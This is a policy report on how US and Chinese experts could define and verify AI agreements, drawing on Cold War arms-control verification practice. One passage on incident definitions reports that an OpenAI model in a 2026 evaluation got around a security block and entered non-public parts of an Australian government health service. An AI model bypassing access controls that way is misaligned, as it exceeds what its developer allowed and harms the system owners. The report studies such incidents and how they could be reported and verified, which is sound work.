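1. Before first using a type of equipment, the visitors sent the host a set of it with circuit diagrams. The host had 45 days to examine every component and to say in writing what it rejected.
2. For each test, the visitors could deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose one for use and added its own seals without opening it.
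3. The host took the other set away and could inspect it for 30 days with no visitors present.
4. The visitors could accompany the chosen set to the test site, where both sides checked their seals before opening it.
5. After the test, the host could inspect the used equipment for another 30 days.

If the visitors hid a spying device in one of the two sets of equipment, there was an even chance that the host would choose that set to inspect. If they hid devices in both, the host was certain to have one to examine. The host had no chance to alter the set that would take the measurements. The method depended on the host's engineers being able to recognise a hidden device.

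The experts were stricter about the sensing cables, which ran closest to the bomb. While the visitors watched, the host randomly mixed the cables from both sets into two new sets. It chose one for use and could cut up to 150 metres of cable from the other. The visitors could save money by bringing only one set of equipment, but the host would then inspect it without them present before they used it.

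Even a cable that worked as agreed might pick up signals that revealed something about the bomb. The host therefore supplied an "anti-intrusiveness device", of a type both sides had approved, to block any signal unrelated to the yield. The visitors installed it under observation, and both sides could test it until the final rehearsal. Once everyone had left the area, only the host could trigger it. When the visitors recovered their data, they made two identical copies, and the host chose which one to keep.

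### A coordinating group for each test

The treaty's commission had the same name as New START's, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, but was a separate body. The protocol required it to set up a Coordinating Group, defined as a working group of the commission, for every test that the other side wanted to verify. At least on paper, the Coordinating Group therefore has a clearer public record than the working groups of the SCC and of New START.

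The leader of the visitors' technical team served as their representative, and all their members had to come from the approved list of people who could work at the sites. The group first met in the host's capital within 25 days of the request to verify a test. On the first day, the host gave a list of its planned activities and, for on-site work, the position of each explosion to the nearest ten metres. The visitors had 15 days to say what they would do and what support they needed. The two sides then had ten days to agree on a schedule, so it would be settled within 50 days of the request.

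The group had more authority than the SCC's working groups, which could only prepare texts for the commissioners. Agreements between its two representatives bound both governments, except on a few matters the protocol excluded, such as special arrangements for tests in very large cavities and the public release of information. Questions the group could not settle went immediately to the full commission, which made sense because a drilling crew could be waiting for an answer.

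After each test, the visiting team's leader wrote a factual report listing the work done, the data collected and any remaining ambiguities. The host's representative could add comments, and both signed. They did not have to agree on what an ambiguity meant, so the report could record a disagreement without delaying the next test.

The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, and its verification rights applied to tests from late June 1991. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in October 1990, so the Americans never measured a Soviet test under the treaty with the system they had spent years demanding.

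### X-rays at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty raised a similar problem at the Votkinsk missile plant, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, and both travelled in closed canisters. American inspectors permanently stationed outside the plant needed to know that no SS-20 was leaving in an SS-25 canister.

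The treaty let the Americans install imaging equipment, and they chose a large X-ray machine called CargoScan. An X-ray of a whole missile would have shown them much more than its type, so the Special Verification Commission had to settle the machine's technical characteristics and the procedures for using it. It did so in an agreement of December 1989. Although the two sides had agreed on the equipment in principle years earlier, they still disagreed about how to operate it, and because of this the Soviets sent several missiles out of the plant in March 1990 without letting the Americans X-ray them. Washington protested, and the two governments resolved the dispute soon afterwards.

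### Devices that would check AI chips

An AI agreement could create the same two fears in a data centre. Suppose two governments agree that developers must test certain models before releasing them. Inspectors would need to know which models and code the chips were running. The host would worry about theft, because the data passing between chips could include the model weights. The inspectors would worry that the host was showing them a harmless program while the chips ran a different one.

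*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to check compliance. Security features inside AI chips could keep a protected log of what the chips run. Network taps, separate devices on the cables between chips, could copy the traffic and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure physical quantities such as electrical power, while inspectors reran part of the declared work on other computers to see whether the results matched. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies would provide further evidence that does not depend on new equipment.

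Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add the simpler option of limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. During training, groups of chips have to exchange corrections to the model, whereas a finished model mostly exchanges text with its users. For example, a model with a trillion parameters might produce two terabytes of corrections at each step. Sending these over a link that carries one megabyte a second would take 23 days, but the same link could serve text to thousands of users. Developers could partly get around this limit by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often.

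| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras that count and watch chips | Usable now, if the host allows access |
| Security features in chips | Common in some forms, but not secure enough against a determined state |
| Network taps | Could be added to existing chips; software to analyse the traffic still unsolved |
| Power sensors and repeated work | Could be added to existing data centres; needs computers that both sides trust |
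| Limits on data links | Needs only small changes to existing technology |

The two reports' estimates are broadly consistent. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of a secure add-on processor for AI chips in less than two years, but that most methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a state could probably get around both on-chip and add-on methods until research made substantial progress. Both reports relied on analysis and expert interviews, and neither tested a device against a hostile government.

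### Could both sides accept the same device?

Baker and colleagues want both governments to vet the network taps, and they recommend open designs for the security features in chips. With a joint design, engineers from each country can look for weaknesses before anyone builds the device. They still have to check that the factory built what they designed, and the 1990 method of choosing units at random could help with that.

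Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 devices, 20 of which it has tampered with. If the other side picks 100 at random and takes them apart, it has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. If the supplier has tampered with only one, the chance is 10 per cent. Random inspection is therefore better at exposing a scheme that needs many altered devices, such as hiding a large training run, than at preventing the theft of a model through a single device. To prevent theft, the host would also need to control what leaves the building, much as the anti-intrusiveness device blocked unwanted signals from the cable.

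Taking a chip apart is also less conclusive than cutting up a cable. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and a small change among them can create a hidden way in. According to Baker and colleagues, comparing a scanned chip with its published design is an open research problem. A software update can also change what a device does after inspectors have approved it, so the two sides would have to approve the software as well and make sure the device could run nothing else.

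The computers that analyse the evidence need protection too. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides guard physically. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the host's work there and take away only the result, without copying the model. The test-ban protocol had a simpler version of this arrangement, in which both sides sealed the doors when the visitors left their recording stations before a test.

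### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to evaluate advanced models, and some of these institutes have run tests together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They compared results on general knowledge, answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. Small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the scores, so the institutes learned more about their methods than about the model.

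In a second exercise, published in June 2025, a larger group of institutes tested whether two openly available models would refuse harmful requests in ten languages, including Mandarin. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also compared another AI model's grades of the answers with those of human reviewers, and concluded that people still needed to check the model's grading. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and again showed that settings such as the number of attempts could affect the result.

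These exercises show that experts from different countries can agree on an evaluation, run it separately and find out why their results differ, as an AI commission's working group would need to do. But the institutes belonged to friendly governments, and China was not part of their network. They mostly used models that were already public, so nobody had to protect the weights or worry that a partner had supplied a weaker model for the test.

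The United States and China could begin with a public model for the same reason. Each would run the agreed tests on its own computers, and their experts would compare scores and settings. This would help them agree on methods, but not on whether to let each other's equipment into a data centre.

They would need something closer to the 1988 experiment for that. Each government could run an agreed training job on its own chips while visiting engineers measured it with their own devices, and the two teams could then compare their readings with the known values. The Americans and Soviets held their first explosion eight months after agreeing to the idea, but they already had working instruments. Engineers would first have to build most of the devices for AI.

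## What would a US–China group of AI experts have to settle?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have no treaty limiting AI and no consultative commission. American and Chinese experts would have to define almost every term themselves, whereas the SCC's experts started in 1973 with a treaty text and had to fill its gaps.

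### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) describes both steps and the agreement Donald Trump and Xi reached in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new government dialogue.

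The first US–China exchange on AI in Trump's second term took place within trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, with tariffs and critical minerals also on the agenda (ChinaTechNews, *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges".

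Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published afterwards. Both announced, in almost the same words, a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, while the State Council called it "AI".

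*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed on the new name. The difference could matter in a legal text, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that is much better than humans at all mental tasks. A government trying to avoid reporting an "SI incident" could argue that its model did not meet that definition.

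In the autumn, Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood the channel was already running. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two governments had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the Chinese government did not list those topics in its summary. Neither government had published who would staff the channel, what they would report through it or what should happen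 after a warning.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 杨 and 王 (2026) quote Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but they do not mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

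It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for that month. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentions the exchange, though officials may have met privately. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These are agreements between leaders, and few could be carried out as they stand. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

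### Two ways to organise the experts

One option is to copy the arms control commissions between Washington and Moscow. Each government would send its own delegation, the experts would meet as equals, and nothing would take effect until both governments agreed.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a more centralised design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

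In their draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement. The United States and China are its first members, and other powerful states can join later. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and verification, which include finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory onward, checking what the chips are used for and enforcing a ban on certain research. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted.

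| | National components | Central technical body |
|---|---|---|
| Experts work for | Their own governments | The agreement's own organisation |
| Decisions | Both governments agree on each text | The Council sets the rules and the body applies them |
| Working pattern | Sessions a few times a year | Permanent |
| Information about chips | Each side keeps its own and shares what it must | The body collects it from both sides |
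| Check on the experts | Instructions from the capital | The Council, and each country's own verification |

The entries for the central body add to the proposal's summary, because a body with these duties would need permanent staff and records. The last entry comes directly from Scher and colleagues, who want the United States and China to keep checking each other independently. An intelligence agency might still find a hidden data centre that the body missed.

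The amount of work is the best argument for a permanent body. An H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Sixteen of them at 40 per cent of that speed perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations (FLOP) in 18 days. Many university laboratories could do that, and under the draft each would need approval before starting. Diplomats who meet twice a year could not process those requests.

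However, a single body that knew the location and use of every large group of chips in both countries would be an attractive target for spies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. A permanent body could also still deadlock. If both of the Council's founding members had to approve a decision, either could block it, as either side could in the BCC.

The two governments are much closer to the first design. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. National components could define incidents and compare tests without any limit on training. The governments would need a permanent staff only if they adopted a limit that required daily decisions, and the staff's rules would still depend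 on definitions that experts from both sides had accepted.

### A reportable incident

Days after the Washington summit, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a list of possible topics for the November dialogue. According to the list, the two sides would first have to agree on what makes a risk "major" and when a model is seriously out of control. They would then need to decide which events to report, how quickly, and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

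Two events from 2026 show how much depends on the definition. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were not open to the public. CCTV News reported that the model had met a security block while collecting data and found its own way around it. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records.

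In the other event, according to CCTV News, citing CNN, a US military patrol on the high seas prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer checked the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

| Possible test for an incident | Australian health service | Merchant ship |
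|---|---|---|
| The model went beyond what its developer allowed | Yes | No |
| It entered another country's computers | Yes | No |
| It could have led to the use of force | Unlikely | Yes |
| The United States and China were both directly affected | No | Not as far as the account shows |

A definition based on loss of control would cover only the Australian case, while the ship would be covered only if the definition were based on military danger. If the experts limited the channel to events that directly affected both countries, it might cover neither. But a model that can break into an Australian system can probably break into a Chinese one, so Beijing would have good reason to want a warning about the Australian case. A sensible rule would require notice of any model still outside its developer's control, wherever it was, and of any incident that was already over but had reached the other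 country's systems or forces.

The group would have to decide when the deadline for reporting an incident starts. OpenAI apologised on 28 September for something its model had done in June. A 30-day limit could run from the day the model acted, the day the company noticed or the day the government found out. Governments also had 30 days under the SCC's 1985 rule on air-defence radars, but their own crews had switched on the radars, so they knew immediately. In AI, a private company usually knows first. Each government would therefore have to require its companies to report incidents to it before it could promise to report them to the other government.

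Thirty days is also too long when a model is still active. The experts could ask for a short notice within a day, giving the time, the type of model and the systems affected, and a fuller explanation within a month. The short notice could help a victim tell a runaway test from an intelligence operation, which it cannot do if it sees only an intrusion from American computers. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

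A warning could also be false, or an attacker could send one to cover a deliberate operation. The warning would therefore have to contain something the other side could check, such as the network addresses the model had used.

The ship incident also shows a problem with the reported understanding on military decisions. An analyst wrote the report, officers planned the boarding and a crew prepared to carry it out, so humans would have been involved throughout even if the boarding had gone ahead on false information. An officer prevented it by checking what the report was based on. To turn "human involvement" into an agreed procedure, experts could require that the person who approves an operation know which evidence came from AI and have time to check it against another source. They would also have to define what makes a military action "major", a word Bessent used but did not explain.

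### A covered chip

Scher and colleagues express computing power in H100 equivalents. Their draft bans groups of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Experts would need a way to convert other chips into H100 equivalents. The simplest is to compare how fast they do arithmetic. A chip that performs 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would count as 2.5 H100s, so an owner could keep six of them unmonitored (15 equivalents) but not seven (17.5). However, this measure leaves out memory speed. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but reads its memory about 40 per cent faster. That helps a great deal when a model is producing text, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights. An H200 would therefore count as one H100 for some work and about 1.4 for other work.

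Graybeal worried that exact numbers could be designed around, and adding up H100 equivalents makes that harder. If an agreement covered only chips at least as fast as an H100, a manufacturer could sell one that was 10 per cent slower. If the limit applied to the total instead, 20 of those chips would still count as 18 H100s. But the experts would need a minimum speed to avoid counting game consoles, and a determined buyer could then collect thousands of chips just below that cutoff.

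They would also have to define a "group" of chips. An owner with 20,000 chips could put 16 in each of 1,250 rooms and claim to have no large group. Distance is a poor test, since developers can link chips in different buildings. A better rule would treat chips as one group if they have the same owner or if their data connections are fast enough for training.

Politics would make these technical choices harder. Bessent said in November that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese experts might suspect that an American definition of a covered chip was a new export control. They might also be unwilling to share the specifications of Chinese chips, which the Americans would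 need for the conversion.

The experts could avoid part of this problem by writing a test program that resembles real training and timing it on chips from both countries. This would give them a conversion figure without showing them how either chip works inside. Manufacturers can tune a chip to do well or badly on a known program, so the experts would have to choose the final version shortly before the test.

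### An acceptable evaluation

A warning channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri therefore argues in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He adds that an idea that has become US policy stands in the way. Bessent's agenda went less far, since he wanted to exchange best practices for testing but did not propose requiring tests.

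Even an exchange of practices requires some common terms. Suppose the two sides want to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer system, and it succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts. With one attempt, it will probably fail. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92

The experts would have to agree on how many attempts a model gets in a test, which tools it may use, how much time it has and how much human help it gets. Otherwise, one laboratory could truthfully report that a model usually fails to break into a system, while another reports that the same model almost always succeeds. The AI safety institutes had this problem in their joint exercises.

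They would also need to agree on how much testing is enough to show that a model is safe. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, its real success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It takes about 300 consecutive failures to lower that figure to 1 per cent. For a task that takes a model several hours, 300 attempts could be expensive, and developers in a hurry to release a product would object.

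The experts would also have to settle which version of a model to test. Developers add safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can often remove them. If anyone can download the model, the experts should test it both with and without its safeguards. If it stays on the company's own computers, testing the version that users will see may be enough, unless the main concern is theft of the weights.

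The test questions are sensitive too. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains information about making one, and a good test of hacking may reveal software flaws that an intelligence agency wants to keep secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. The two sides could do this by sharing the test method and scoring rules while each wrote its own secret questions. Their scores would not be exactly comparable, but they could make comparison easier by also running a shared set of harmless questions of similar difficulty.

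### Counting a training run

Training compute looks like the easiest term to define, because it is a number. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, for 90 days. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and the training compute is:

20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

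This is about 60 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The same chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 35 hours and 10<sup>22</sup> in 21 minutes.

Inspectors could check the figure in another way. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in training, each of the model's parameters takes part in about six operations: two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it. With N parameters and D tokens, the training compute C is:

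C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, in line with the figure calculated from the chips. If a developer declared a much smaller model after using 20,000 chips for 90 days, inspectors would have reason to ask what else the chips had been used for.

The two methods will rarely agree exactly. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N should include only that fraction. Many developers also repeat part of the calculation to save memory, which can increase the number of operations by up to a third without improving the model. An agreement would have to allow for such differences, and a dishonest developer could hide a small run within the allowance.

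**Number format.** Chips can do arithmetic with long, precise numbers or short, rough ones. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 16-bit numbers can typically do twice as many with 8-bit numbers. If inspectors saw 20,000 chips running for 90 days and assumed 16-bit numbers when the developer had used 8-bit ones, they would calculate 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, half the real figure of 12 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

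The experts could instead give operations on shorter numbers less weight. The American export rules of 2022 multiplied a chip's speed by the length of its numbers, which gives the same result for 16-bit and 8-bit work. That is a reasonable way to compare chips, but for training runs it would let developers train nearly the same model and report half the total by switching to shorter numbers. It is simpler to count every operation equally and make developers declare the format, so that inspectors can convert chip time into operations.

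**Reinforcement learning.** After training a model on text, developers usually train it further on tasks. The model makes many attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains it on the results. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, since the model is only making predictions. Suppose the model with 500 billion parameters produces 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on the better half. Producing the attempts takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the training takes 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total is 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> or 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, depending on whether the experts count the computation used to produce the attempts.

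Chip time is a particularly poor guide here, because chips that produce text one token at a time often work far below their top speed. At 10 per cent of top speed, the 20,000 chips would need 58 days to produce those attempts. An inspector who assumed they ran at 40 per cent would calculate 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, four times the real figure.

**Generated training data.** Developers also train new models on text that older models have written. If a model of the same size wrote half of the 20 trillion tokens, it used another 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the experts left this out, a developer could lower its count by shifting compute from training to generating text. If they included it, they would have to decide how to treat a developer that uses the same text for five models, or buys it from a company that will not reveal how large its own model is. They would also have to decide how far back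 to count. If they added the compute used to train the older model, and then the compute behind that model's own training text, every count would include much of the industry's past compute.

**Splitting a run.** A developer could train for 45 days, save the weights and pass them to a partner company, which trains for another 45 days. Each would report 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model that took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. To prevent this, the count has to stay with the weights when they change owners. Developers can also train several models separately and merge them, and the merged model's count should then be the sum of theirs.

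Together these choices can decide whether a project is legal. Suppose the limit is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. With the narrow answers, one company reports 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and its partner, which also does the reinforcement learning, reports 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so both are under the limit. With the broad answers, the total for the same model is 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly twice the limit.

### A counting rule on the 1974 pattern

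A counting rule could have the same five parts as the SCC's dismantling procedures. The draft below is an illustration, with placeholder figures for the experts to negotiate.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Object | Any model with a training compute above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Steps | Count each multiplication and each addition as one operation, in any number format. Include all training, all reinforcement learning attempts, and the writing of any generated text used in training. Begin with the count of the weights from which training started. For a merged model, add the counts of its parts, but include any shared earlier training only once. |
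| Missing records | Multiply the number of chips by their top speed in the format used, and by the whole time they were available for the run. If the format is unknown, use the fastest one. |
| End state | The developer keeps a sealed record of the chips, dates, number formats and data, with a digital fingerprint of the final weights, for five years. |
| Deadline | The developer completes the first count within 30 days of passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a final count within 30 days of the end of training. |
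| Notification | Each government gives the other its list of models and counts twice a year, in the commission. |

In 1974 the experts designed their steps so that restoring a launcher would take about as long as building one. A similar requirement for this rule would be that a developer cannot substantially lower the count by rearranging the same work. The draft meets this requirement for split runs, merged models and changes of number format. It does less well with text bought from an outside company, because the developer may not know how much compute was used to produce it. For such text, the experts could set a standard compute figure per token, high enough that buying text would not lower the count.

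The line on missing records gives developers a reason to keep good ones. In the example, 20,000 chips running at top speed for 90 days with 16-bit numbers would count as 16 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, two and a half times the real figure. If the developer could not show which number format it had used, that count would double.

The draft necessarily leaves out the operations a model performs for its users, since a popular model may use more compute answering questions than it did in training. But developers also train on conversations with users, and the draft would count the operations used to write those answers once the answers became training data. Companies would probably object, and the experts might exempt text that a model wrote for a paying customer. They would then have to stop developers from posing as customers of their own models to produce exempt training data.

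### Can anyone see what is being counted?

Satellites could photograph a missile silo that was left open for six months. They can also photograph a data centre, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering users' questions. A developer can also copy a model's weights, which are stored as a file, without leaving a trace outside the building. A sceptic could fairly conclude that even careful counting rules would restrain only the side that obeyed them.

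Scher and colleagues reply that governments could observe the chips even if they could not observe the training. AI chips are expensive and specialised, a few companies make most of the important components, and developers of the most advanced models need thousands of chips. To find them, governments could combine factory records, data on electricity use, short-notice inspections, and reports from owners and whistleblowers. Inspectors with physical access could then check what the chips were doing, though Baker and colleagues doubt that existing devices could do this reliably.

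The strength of this reply depends on the compute limit. A secret project would need about 4,900 chips like the H100 to reach 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year. Someone would have to buy or smuggle the chips, which would draw roughly 7 megawatts with servers and cooling. A project would need only 80 chips to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year. They would cost $2.5 million at the 2025 price and use about as much electricity as 90 American homes. The strict limit that Scher and colleagues prefer is therefore much harder to check than a looser one. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better methods let developers do more with the same compute each year. Their ban on unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100 equivalents is meant to address this problem, but inspectors would then have to find rooms containing only 80 chips.

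Counting rules would be useful even with imperfect monitoring. Without a common definition, a government confronted with a leaked document about a 90-day run could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had counted differently. Once both sides have signed the same rule, the document can be checked directly against the declaration. The 1974 procedures gave the Americans the same advantage when Soviet dismantling ran late.

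Incidents are easier to observe than training in one respect, because the victim may notice them. If an American model broke into a Chinese government system, Chinese security staff might discover the break-in even if Washington didn't report it. A government that expects the other side to discover an incident has a strong reason to report it first. It has much less reason to report a model that escaped its developer's control without affecting anything abroad, so the other side would depend on company staff to report it.

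## Who would sit in such a group?

The people who write rules for counting training compute need experience training large models, and most people with that experience work for companies. Staffing the SCC was easier because the people who understood missiles, radars and submarines already worked for the two governments as officers, analysts and officials.

### Soldiers, officials and a "missile man"

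Sidney Graybeal spent years assessing Soviet missiles for the CIA before he negotiated about them. In October 1962 he helped to brief President Kennedy on the ones in Cuba. He later told the American broadcaster WGBH that Kennedy first asked how soon the Soviets could fire them, and that the head of the photo interpreters called Graybeal "our missile man". According to the archive's summary of *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Sidney Graybeal, 1986* (1986), the analysts had used photographs of missiles in Red Square parades and information from the spy Oleg Penkovsky. Graybeal later joined the SALT I delegation, so as commissioner he knew both the weapons and the bargaining behind the treaty.

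Robert Buchheim, a later commissioner, also had a technical background. In 1958, at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, he led the team that wrote a handbook on spaceflight for Congress. Ustinov, his Soviet counterpart, was a general, while the Americans relied on their deputy commissioners for military experience. One of them, Brigadier General Georgi, led the American side of both working groups in 1974. An officer could say what a crew or shipyard could manage, and probably made it harder for the armed forces to disown the result.

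The ten executive branch officials at the 1979 hearing of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations give an idea of the other experts available in Washington. They included two colonels from the Joint Chiefs' office, the deputy director of the Pentagon's SALT task force, a State Department specialist on strategic forces, the arms control agency's general counsel and three CIA officials. They came from the agencies that supplied the SCC delegation's advisers, though they were not the delegation itself. None worked for the companies that built American missiles. The government could do without the manufacturers because it had ordered the weapons, tested them and trained the crews.

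Buchheim told the senators that his colleagues had worked hard knowing they could never receive public recognition, and called the SCC a "silent service". The lack of recognition hurts a colonel or a civil servant fairly little, since their superiors know what they have done and can promote them. An AI researcher's reputation depends much more on published work and well-known products, so three years of private meetings could leave a researcher with nothing to show the next employer.

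### Where the AI experts work

The closest American equivalent to the technical agencies behind the SCC is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its current name follows the government's switch to "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

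Under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses "adversary" systems, looks for hidden back doors in them and represents American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. In March 2026 its focus areas included tracking competition with China, according to a NIST presentation (2026).

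The centre's staff therefore know Chinese models well. NIST lists their 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, among the centre's recent work. Chinese officials might see these evaluators as opponents, but Soviet officials negotiated with Graybeal despite his years at the CIA. The mandate to resist foreign regulation is a bigger problem, because a joint rule on AI would regulate American companies. The President would have to give the centre's staff different instructions for work in a commission.

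The centre is also small for the work it already has. Its budget for the 2026 fiscal year is $10 million, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). Federal salaries stop at about $250,000, a fraction of what companies pay even a median AI specialist, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants the government to hire more such people. At the top salary, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told him in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop,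 2026).

The centre has been recruiting to carry out 17 tasks from the administration's AI plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers federal jobs, places for guest researchers and arrangements with non-profits. But NIST's notice for an AI research scientist requires US citizenship, which excludes many of the foreign researchers in American laboratories.

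The government also has a team that resembles an SCC component. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that tests AI models for risks to national security. Its experts come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The State Department, which would normally supply diplomats and treaty lawyers, is not among the founding members.

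A government can attract senior people from AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which would have no seat in a US–China group, hired Geoffrey Irving, for example, after he had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began in early 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Beijing could staff much of its component from these bodies but, like Washington, would still need to learn from the companies, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, that train its leading models.

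### Twelve people on each side

The American side had only five people at one meeting of the SCC's naval working group in 1974. An AI group would cover more fields, but only some of its members would need to attend any one meeting. The roster below is an example for one government and assumes the agreement covers incidents, evaluations, chips and training compute.

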